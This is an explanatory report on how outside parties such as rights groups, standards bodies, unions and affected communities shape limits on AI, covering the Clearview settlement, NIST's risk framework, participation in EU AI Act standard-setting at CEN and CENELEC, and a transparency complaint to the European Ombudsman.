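# How Civil Society, Standards Bodies and Affected Communities Set Limits on AI

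## Who sets limits on AI from outside, and what they can do

Companies and governments build and use AI systems, but people who do neither also help decide what those systems may do. They write technical standards, lobby for laws, bargain over contracts, sue, and appeal to the public. In 2020, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group, sued the American company Clearview AI in Illinois, where the law forbids companies to collect a person's faceprint (a numerical description of the face) without consent. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from websites and used them to build a searchable database of faceprints. The other plaintiffs included organisations that work with immigrants, sex workers and survivors of sexual violence. Under the settlement of May 2022, Clearview may not give most private companies anywhere in the United States access to the database,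 and for five years it may not serve customers in Illinois, including state and local police. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police forces elsewhere.

The Clearview settlement set an operational boundary, a stated limit on where, for what, on whom or under what conditions an AI system may be used. The plaintiffs had no part in Clearview's internal decisions, but a statute let private people sue.

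Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write technical standards by consensus among their members. In slides, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2026), distinguishes standards, which need consensus and the approval of a recognised body, from the voluntary guidelines that government agencies publish. Trade associations represent the companies in an industry and are outsiders only in a loose sense, since many of their members build or sell AI. Advocacy groups campaign for rights or for consumers, environmental groups press companies about the electricity and water that data centres use, and researchers test systems and publish what they find. Unions bargain with deployers (the organisations that use an AI system in their own work) and can strike.

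Affected communities are the people who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. For example, a man arrested after a false face match has probably never seen the software. Such people may know more than anyone about how a system goes wrong, but they seldom have the staff or money to tell its makers. NIST's list of those who sent it comments includes the Consumer Technology Association and the wireless industry association CTIA, as well as the research group Centre for the Governance of AI and several people writing in their own names.

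### Four roles in the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, gives an official account of what these outsiders are for. Congress asked for it in a 2020 law. The first part explains how to think about AI risks and who is involved in them. The second sets out four functions for organisations: govern (set up policies and responsibilities), map (establish the context and the possible harms), measure, and manage. Outsiders contributed to the document through three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. According to NIST's resource centre for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months.

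NIST calls everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system an "AI actor". The primary audience consists of the actors who perform or manage the design, development, deployment, evaluation and use of systems. A separate audience informs them. It may include trade associations, standards bodies, researchers, advocacy groups, environmental groups, civil society organisations, end users, and individuals and communities whom a system might affect. Unions do not appear by name, though they fit under civil society organisations. NIST gives this second audience four roles:

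- Its members can supply context and help others understand a system's impacts, as when benefit claimants explain to a welfare office that their irregular income comes from seasonal work and is no sign of fraud.
- They can be a source of formal or quasi-formal norms, as ISO is for NIST, which takes its definitions of reliability, accuracy and safety from ISO documents.
- They can designate boundaries for AI operation, whether technical, societal, legal or ethical, as the ACLU and its partners did for Clearview.
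- They can promote discussion of the trade-offs between values such as civil liberties, equity, the environment and the economy, as when an environmental group asks whether a new data centre's services justify the water it will draw.

The four kinds of boundary are technical, legal, societal and ethical. A minimum image quality for face matching is a technical boundary, and a court order is a legal one. A town's settled refusal to allow face recognition in its schools would be a societal boundary, and a medical association's rule that no program may deliver a terminal diagnosis would be an ethical one.

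The third role, designating boundaries, is much the strongest on paper because it goes beyond offering an opinion. But NIST writes only that these actors "can" do the four things, and its framework contains no procedure for putting a boundary set by outsiders into effect within an organisation. The Clearview boundary holds because a court can enforce the settlement. If the ACLU had sent the same terms in a letter, Clearview could have ignored them.

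### Why the framework needs norms from outside

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. After estimating a risk, an organisation still has to decide whether to accept it. That decision depends on its risk tolerance, which NIST defines as the readiness to bear risk to achieve one's objectives, but NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance.

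Suppose two hospitals buy the same program for sorting emergency patients. One will accept the program misjudging one serious case in a thousand, and the other will accept one in a hundred. Both can map, measure and manage their risks as NIST advises and truthfully report that they follow its framework, even though the second hospital tolerates an error rate ten times as high.

So the tolerance has to come from somewhere else. NIST mentions legal and regulatory requirements, and the policies and norms that system owners, organisations, industries, communities or policy makers establish. If a patients' group or a professional body outside the hospital gets a norm accepted, the hospital's threshold moves, and the hospital then uses the rest of the framework to meet it. Where no established guidelines exist, NIST advises organisations to define a reasonable tolerance for themselves.

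An organisation may also have to choose between a more accurate system and one whose outputs people can interpret, or may find that a privacy-protecting technique lowers accuracy where data are sparse. NIST writes that analysis can reveal such a trade-off and its size but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at play in the context. It says organisations should resolve trade-offs transparently and in a way they can justify, but does not specify whose values should count.

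The people who set the tolerance often do not live with the result. NIST acknowledges that residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has taken the measures it intends to take, falls directly on end users and on affected individuals and communities. It says the provider (the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market) should document the residual risks to inform end users. This helps a nurse who uses the sorting program but does little for the patient in the waiting room, who is not a user.

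NIST sets one limit itself. When a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophe is possible, organisations should safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risk. Someone must still judge which risks are unacceptable. NIST also admits that using its framework will not by itself give organisations the right incentives.

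### The ACLU's objection and the final wording

NIST's second draft, published in August 2022, described end users and "affected entities" as an additional audience with "an important consultative role to the primary audiences". The ACLU (2022) thought this role was too small. In a letter of 29 September, it replied that communities which feel the effects of AI must be key decision-makers throughout a system's life, with protections they can act on and resources to use them. It welcomed NIST's advice that diverse teams should make decisions about AI risk. But a company can hire a diverse team without consulting the people its system affects, and the ACLU wanted affected communities to be a core part of the decision-making.

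In the letter, the ACLU argued that people should get information about how a system works, along with the ability to opt out without penalty, correct false data, contest a decision or the use of the system altogether, and obtain a remedy for harm. It did not trust explanations alone, since the organisation that deploys a system often explains it too and can shape the explanation in its own favour.

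It also found too little guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all, and on how to consider alternatives that use no AI. This is connected to the first complaint, because people who get a say only after an organisation has decided to build a system can ask for improvements, but it is too late for them to ask the organisation not to build it.

When NIST published the final text four months later, it had removed the word "consultative" from the passage and changed the "additional" audience to a "separate" one that "informs the primary audience". The draft had already mentioned norms, boundaries and trade-offs in running sentences, but the final text makes them more prominent by putting them in a list of things these actors can do. NIST also moved end users and affected entities from the start of the description to the end of a list that begins with trade associations.

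Informing a decision gives people no more say than being consulted about it, and arguably less, since being consulted at least implies that someone asked. NIST removed the word the ACLU disliked but kept the relationship it described. It is impossible to tell from the two texts whether the ACLU's letter caused the edit, because many others also commented.

The final text includes part of what the ACLU wanted on the question of whether to build a system at all. It makes all AI actors jointly responsible for determining whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for a given purpose, and it calls for a broad set of interested parties to inform any decision to commission or deploy a system. Its second part lists viable non-AI alternatives among the factors to consider when managing risk. This is much better than omitting the question, but the text does not explain how an organisation should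 weigh a computer program against an alternative such as hiring three more caseworkers.

NIST's framework is voluntary, so it cannot give anyone a veto; only a law, a court or a contract can do that. But NIST could still have advised organisations to share decisions with the people they affect, just as it advises them to document residual risk.

### Where the framework stands in December 2026

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House called on NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework and eliminate its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change (the text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan lists this among its "recommended policy actions", but it is in effect an instruction, because NIST is an agency under the president. NIST has acted on it, or at least begun a revision.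 In June 2026 the agency's main page for the framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August NIST described a revised version as in progress.

The White House's list of deletions does not include participation by outsiders. The fourth role may still change, because its description includes equity and the environment among the values that people should discuss, and these are close to two of the three subjects on the list. This is a guess, as NIST had not released the wording by August.

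NIST has also changed its main forum for working with outside organisations. On 29 May 2026 it renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and announced that the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. The original consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations. The new one has six task groups, on subjects such as evaluation methods, templates for documenting AI systems, and chemical and biological security. One group will prepare "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST hands to the private bodies that write the final ones. The renaming continued a shift that began the year before, when NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop reported.

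According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, individuals cannot join the consortium, and members must be legal entities with expertise, products, data or models to contribute. Members sign a research agreement that limits their public statements about the consortium to one approved paragraph, and they are to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A trade association can easily accept these terms, but they are a real drawback for a campaign group, whose main instrument is public criticism. A loose group of tenants or benefit claimants would have to form an organisation before it could join.

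A change of vocabulary can also confuse anyone who looks these documents up. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day but still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some other agencies still using "AI" in December.

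### How much power participation gives

"Participation" can mean anything from reading a notice to stopping a project. The usual way to measure it comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969, drawing on urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only pretend to involve people. She grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, because citizens may hear and be heard but have no assurance that anyone will heed them. The top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control) give citizens increasing degrees of real power.

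Four levels are enough for comparing cases of AI. The hospital's sorting program can serve for all of them.

| Level | What outsiders can do | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what others have decided | The hospital announces that it uses the program |
| Being consulted | Give views before someone else decides | A patients' group comments on the draft rules for its use |
| Sharing a decision | Vote on the outcome or negotiate it | Patients' representatives sit and vote on the committee that approves the program |
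| Holding a veto | Stop the use | The program cannot start, or must stop, if the patients' group refuses |

At the first two levels, somebody else makes the decision. Only the last two give outsiders decision power, the ability to block, approve or enforce. On this scale, the NIST framework offers outsiders consultation, both in its final text and in how NIST wrote it. The Clearview plaintiffs came close to a veto, though one that covered only certain customers.

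The Clearview case fits the ladder imperfectly. Arnstein was thinking mostly of programmes in which officials decide how much to involve citizens, and Clearview didn't involve them at all. The ladder also measures how much power people have, regardless of what decisions they have power over. A veto over the colour of a warning label matters less than a well-timed comment on whether to buy the system. Arnstein knew that her scheme was crude, and wrote that a real ladder might have 150 rungs and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc.

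Research finds that participation in AI is mostly consultation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined published projects that had involved stakeholders and drew on interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Most of the projects asked people for input on particular features of a system, and few gave them a say in larger decisions, such as what the system should be for. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin, Strait and colleagues, 2023) reported similar limits in commercial laboratories, based on 12 interviews with industry practitioners and other experts. Interviewees described participation as expensive, scattered among teams and hard to reconcile with a fear of exploiting participants. The study concluded that the laboratories' use of participation was piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. Both studies are three years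 old and relied on few interviews, but their findings agree.

General-purpose models are harder for affected communities to influence. In *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), Suresh, Tseng, Young and colleagues argue that no affected community can meaningfully shape a model intended for every use, because the community's knowledge concerns particular uses. They think participation is more likely to work when people in one field, such as clinical care or journalism, set shared rules, or when the people affected by a single application shape that application.

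All three papers deal mainly with participation by invitation, in which a developer decides whether to involve people and how much. A collection of papers about design projects would not cover strikes, lawsuits or city ordinances. The finding that participants rarely make decisions is therefore good evidence of what developers offer, but weak evidence of what outsiders can get when they can rely on a law or contract.

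### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is such a law. It bans some practices outright and permits high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, on conditions that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that providers can use to show that they comply. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie chatbots, have separate duties. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. In July 2026 an amendment changed much of the remaining timetable, which the law firm Orrick summarizes in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas that the Act lists now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.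 For high-risk AI that falls under existing EU product legislation, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the rules for the listed areas unless they are substantially modified, but any system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and these bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

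## European technical standards for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act sets conditions for high-risk systems, such as risk management, suitable data and human oversight, but it seldom specifies how much of each is enough. Legislators left that to technical standards, which are being written by two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC). Companies can choose whether to follow the standards, but those that do get a legal advantage that NIST's framework cannot offer. CEN and CENELEC therefore have a good deal of influence over what the Act requires in practice.

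Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" for safety and left engineers to work out the details in technical standards. For toys, these details include how fast a doll's hair may burn. The AI Act is the first law to use such standards for fundamental rights, as the Paris academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell observed. They are quoted in *Bias baked in*, an investigation of AI standards published in early 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Limiting how fast hair may burn also requires a judgement about how much danger is tolerable, but engineers can measure a flame, and nearly everyone agrees on what they are trying to prevent. With fundamental rights, people may disagree about whether the same hiring figures show discrimination.

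### How a standard gains legal force

The EU calls a standard of this kind a harmonised standard. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained how one comes about in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025, after the Act had passed.
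2. Experts draft the text. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It has five working groups, which aim for consensus.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, without belonging to it.
4. The national standards bodies vote on the final draft.
5. The Commission checks the result against the Act and against its own request.
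6. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
7. From then on, a provider that follows the standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity". The authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

When a provider follows the cited standard, an inspector who doubts whether it properly controls its development work has to find the fault, whereas a provider that uses its own method has to show that the method satisfies the Act, which is expensive and uncertain. Following the standard can therefore be the only practical way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission. Most providers of high-risk systems will also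 assess their own compliance, without an outside examiner, so the standard will often be their main benchmark.

The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. If the standards are inadequate, it can issue its own "common specifications", though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission cites it, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

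EN 18286 was the first AI standard to become a harmonised standard. It covers quality management, meaning the policies, records and responsibilities a provider uses to control its work. It was in public enquiry until January 2026. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reported, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

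### What counts as an acceptable risk

Article 9 of the Act obliges providers to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk is "acceptable", but the Act doesn't quantify that level. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has criticised the ambiguous wording of such requirements. NIST likewise declined to prescribe a risk tolerance. European providers, however, have to satisfy a regulator, so someone must eventually define "acceptable".

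In an invented example, a provider has improved its program for ranking job applicants as far as it thinks reasonable, but the program still wrongly rejects 3 of every 100 qualified applicants, and 6 of every 100 among those over 55. One possible clause would require the provider to set criteria for acceptable risk, write them down and apply them. The provider could comply by deciding that 6 in 100 is tolerable and recording that decision. A stricter clause might forbid the error rate for any age group to exceed the overall rate by more than a quarter. The limit would then be 3.75 in 100, and the program would fail.

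Both clauses look technical, but they also determine who sets the risk tolerance, and neither gives that decision to the applicants. The first leaves it to the company that profits from selling the program, and the second to the committee that chose the figure of a quarter.

Standards bodies usually prefer to specify a process for companies to follow. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a company can complete every prescribed step against bias and the harm may still remain.

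The Commission wants the standards to be more precise. Its checklist for harmonised standards calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the AI drafts and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. More precise standards are easier to enforce, but they also require the committee to settle more of what legislators left open, which makes the committee's membership more important.

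The scope of the draft standard on bias raises the same difficulty. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), in December 2025 it included any bias that was "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged against what they had specified for the system. Suppose a bank's program uses postcodes, which improves its predictions of who will repay but puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. If the bank and the program's provider are content with this, then on a narrow reading the bias is not "unwanted", even though the borrowers object to it.

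The draft can be read more broadly, because it says "includes" and refers to the context of the AI Act, whose purposes cover fundamental rights. But a provider with a commercial interest in the narrow reading could cite the text to support it. Unions, consumer groups and equality bodies had representatives in the committee while the draft contained this wording. Outsiders cannot see whether any of them tried to change it, because CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating organisations.

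### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The best-documented dispute over a clause is about the definition of risk. In 2023 ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it as its quality management standard. A company that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 worldwide would then have had to do little more to meet the European standard.

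ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For the ranking program's provider, the objectives include sales, and the risks include a lawsuit, a delayed launch and the cost of repairs. If rejecting older applicants is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, the provider can treat it as a small risk under ISO's definition. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if it never costs the company anything. The anonymous expert thought ISO's approach would have let companies balance profit against human rights inappropriately.

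Hallensleben's second objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products, and a well-run company can still sell a bad product. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted and depart from it elsewhere. The European Commission also examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, because its concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. The committee wrote EN 18286 instead. CEN and CENELEC have meanwhile put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as an ordinary European standard, which companies may use, but it does not cover all the Act's requirements for quality management.

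This was a victory for the position that rights groups favour, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it. According to CEN-CENELEC, ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that trade union experts met on 13 June 2025 to prepare joint comments on the drafts for risk management and quality management, but it lists neither the comments nor the changes that followed. The Commission's opposition probably mattered most, since a standard it refuses to cite gives nobody a presumption of conformity. That opposition gave strong support to committee members who argued from the text of the Act.

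Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the argument also delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Similar arguments may recur, because Europe takes so many of its standards from the international bodies. CEN reported in December 2023 that it had adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC adopted 81% of its standards from the IEC. In late 2024, more than a third of the documents in progress in JTC 21 were highly similar to international ones. Company employees edited six of seven international texts with a named editor. Consumer and union representatives with a place in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the international committee, so they often first see a text after others have shaped it.

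### Who may speak and who may vote

In a working group, experts speak for themselves or their employers. The group's leader, called a convenor, judges when it has reached consensus, so a well-prepared person can have considerable influence even without a vote. In the full committee, the national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France and DIN in Germany, make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts. Each body forms its position in a national "mirror committee", and its head of delegation has to present that position at the European meeting.

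| Participant | Part in drafting | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| National standards bodies | Appoint experts and send delegations | Yes |
| Experts from companies, universities and elsewhere | Propose and debate text in working groups | Only through a national body's position |
| The four organisations that the EU funds to represent society and small firms | Take part in working groups and meetings | No |
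| Commission officials | Explain the law and review drafts, but do not write them | No, but the Commission decides on citation |
| Members of the public | Comment during the public enquiry | No |

Multinational companies are best placed to use this structure because they can join the national body in each country where they have an office and can easily afford the membership fees. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), recalled an expert defending a comment by another country's expert who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had expressed much the same opinion and turned out to share a line manager. A listener who didn't know this would have mistaken it for broad European agreement.

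Most members of the mirror committees come from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half the members of the French AI committee and civil society 4%. In the British committee, 2 of 89 members came from civil society. The Dutch committee had 52 members, 30 of them from industry, and included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. A Microsoft employee headed the Irish delegation, and JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office. Heads of delegation must follow the agreed national position, which limits what such an employee can do openly, but one member of the committee remarked that a delegate can abstain in a way that encourages others to object.

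A civil society organisation can use the same route if it has the money and staff. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, attended the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 through national delegations. An organisation that joins a national body can help decide how the country votes, which the four EU-funded organisations cannot do as European observers.

### The four funded organisations

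Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standards, provides for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms to be represented in standard-setting, and the EU funds one organisation for each. Officials call these "Annex III organisations", after the annex that sets their criteria. The table gives their average yearly grants and the activity in JTC 21 that the European Commission reported to the Ombudsman.

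| Organisation | Represents | Average yearly EU grant | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Co-chairs the same task group; comments on drafts |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly watches |
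| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |

The grants come to about €4.2 million a year and have to cover all of European standard-setting, from toys to machinery, so only a fraction can go to AI. Small Business Standards (SBS) holds the most influential post of the four organisations because its working group writes the standards that the other standards depend on. But SBS represents businesses, some of which may sell or use AI. A small software company and a rejected job applicant may both dislike a standard that suits Microsoft but disagree about how much testing the small company should have to pay for.

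ETUC and SBS proposed the inclusiveness task group, which began work in January 2023. It surveys the committee's members, suggests ways to widen participation and helps produce the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman's questions. In 2025, ANEC's Cezara Popovici joined ETUC's Philippe Saint-Aubin as co-chair (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). The co-chair role gives unions and consumers some visibility, but it concerns the committee's procedures more than the content of its standards.

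The Commission also named three active participants that lack the special status: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, the network of Europe's national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. They bring knowledge that software engineers often lack. Equality bodies, for example, handle discrimination complaints and know how an apparently neutral rule can exclude people. Like the four funded organisations, they can argue for changes but have no vote of their own.

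Taking part is hard even for organisations with a seat. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that gathering her side's comments while also attending the meetings was a full-time job. The Commission's own evaluation of the standards system, published in June 2025, found similar problems for EU-funded organisations. The process is long and costly, the standards bodies' governance makes participation harder, and many people lack the necessary skills. The evaluation also found that EU money covered most of these organisations' costs, though a grant may cover everything an organisation does and still be far too small for what it would like to do.

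### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made one. It searched the professional network LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21, added people whom others described as members, and filled gaps from conference profiles and similar pages. It found 143 people:

- 54 (38%) worked for corporations.
- 24 (17%) worked for consultancies, which brings the business share to 55%.
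- 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks.
- 13 (9%) came from civil society.
- The other 29 (20%) fell outside these groups.

In March 2025 the inclusiveness task group sent the committee's members a questionnaire. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two findings appear to contradict each other, and each side has cited its own finding in the dispute over whether industry dominates the committee.

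Much of the difference may come from how consultants are classified. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with business, because companies may be paying them to represent their interests and they need not reveal their clients. In a questionnaire, a self-employed consultant could truthfully tick "independent". If all 24 consultants are taken out of the business category, business loses its majority, and 89 of the 143 people in the group's own sample, or 62%, are outside the corporations. The 9% for civil society is compatible with either result, since the questionnaire's majority also includes officials and professors.

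The two counts also covered different people. The Commission knew of more than 200 experts when the group had found 143, and not all committee members publicize their role. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who does, but consultants looking for clients have an obvious motive to do so. The questionnaire may be biased in the other direction, because people who care about inclusiveness may be more willing to answer questions about it. Its detailed results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them. In written answers to the group in January 2025, the Commission had acknowledged that most participants still came from industry.

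Neither count measures influence. An official on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty of its members follow the work and at most five write the standards. If those five come from companies that can pay them to write, a majority of academics and officials among the members has little effect on the text.

The European Commission defends a central role for industry because turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes highly technical knowledge, much of it found in companies. It also argues that companies are the main users of the standards, so a standard they find unworkable would help nobody. Both are sound reasons to include companies. The Commission's officials also told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame for the delays, which would make it unwise to exclude experts.

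But neither point justifies concealing whom the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules on conflicts of interest, balanced membership and disclosure like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers, which is a fair objection to that part of the proposal. On disclosure, it said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing a list of employers would probably not stop anyone from selling standards. Requiring disclosure would keep the expertise and let other members know when seven of the experts speaking worked for the same employer.

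### Late standards and the postponed duties

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In December of that year, eight months before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin, ETUC described the drafts as follows:

| Subject | State of the draft in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | Experts were finishing a review of more than 400 requests for reconsideration |
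| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry due to open on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry due to open on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | New draft due that month, after a restart of the editorial team |
| Cybersecurity | Under extensive redrafting after the Commission found problems |
| Data sets | No working draft yet; the group was asking for more contributions |
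| Bias | No working draft yet |

CEN and CENELEC had already taken emergency measures. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends these measures as exceptional and temporary. It adds that the boards consulted the funded organisations and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

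The small group favours those who were already active, usually those who could afford to be. But the change to the last stage matters more for outsiders. The enquiry already amounted to consultation, and when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote under the fast track, they save its comments for the next version of the standard. A disability group could report a serious mistake in a draft on time, and the standard would still go to the Commission uncorrected. The group would then have to hope for a later correction or persuade the Commission to refuse to cite the standard.

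There is a case for accepting this, because providers without a standard have to guess what the Act means, and small providers can least afford lawyers. A text that has been through the working groups and that the Commission has checked may be better than none. The Commission promised to assess every requested standard before its public enquiry, which should catch some mistakes. But checks by officials cannot replace comments from people who know how a system fails.

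The delay also changed the law. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start of the high-risk duties depend on the availability of standards and other support. The final amendment instead set fixed dates and postponed the duties for the areas listed in the Act by sixteen months, to December 2027. EU governments gave the amendment final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). People denied a job or a loan by an algorithm will therefore wait longer for the Act's protections, partly because a private committee was late with the standards.

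This gives members of a standards committee an unusual kind of power. A company that dislikes a legal duty has a reason to prolong the drafting, since it may gain a postponement even if it loses the argument about the text. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of doing this on purpose, but they offered no proof. There are more ordinary explanations for the delay, such as the novelty of the subject, the shortage of experts and the time needed to resolve civil society's objections. The fixed dates at least weaken the incentive, because further delay by the committee will not automatically postpone the duties again.

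The committee progressed slowly in 2026. A fact sheet published that year on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, listed 18 published documents and 35 under development. The published documents included EN 18286 and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, as well as technical reports on conformity assessment, data governance and environmental sustainability. Technical reports give guidance and cannot create a presumption of conformity. The standard on risk management was still under development, as was the first part of the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider could therefore follow a harmonised standard for organising its work before it had one for deciding which risks are acceptable.

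### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to open up the process, first by asking the Commission directly and then by filing a complaint. In January 2025 the Commission replied, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), that the committee kept minutes and a list of participants but that data protection and copyright prevented their public release. In May the group sent the Commission a lawyer's paper on the subject and formally requested the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group. On 16 July it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU's institutions. Because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, the complaint had to be about the Commission's failure to make them more open.

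The group relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice:

- In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute about building material in Ireland, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them, and referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the work.
- In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits had sought free access to standards that the EU had cited. The Court found an overriding public interest in their disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

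The group argued from these rulings that the rule of law should also govern how the standards are developed. It wanted the Commission to secure a better balance of interests and to ensure that the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working papers were published.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for the standards' content and how the organisations produced it, and she found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. She put thirteen questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of the committee's members and their employers.

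In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it had responsibilities before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and it would review each standard before citing it. But it rejected the group's legal argument. It said that a standard has legal effects only after its citation in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes are not yet law, and the public interest that the Court recognised does not extend to them. It also argued that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission said it held no documents containing the experts' affiliations. The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

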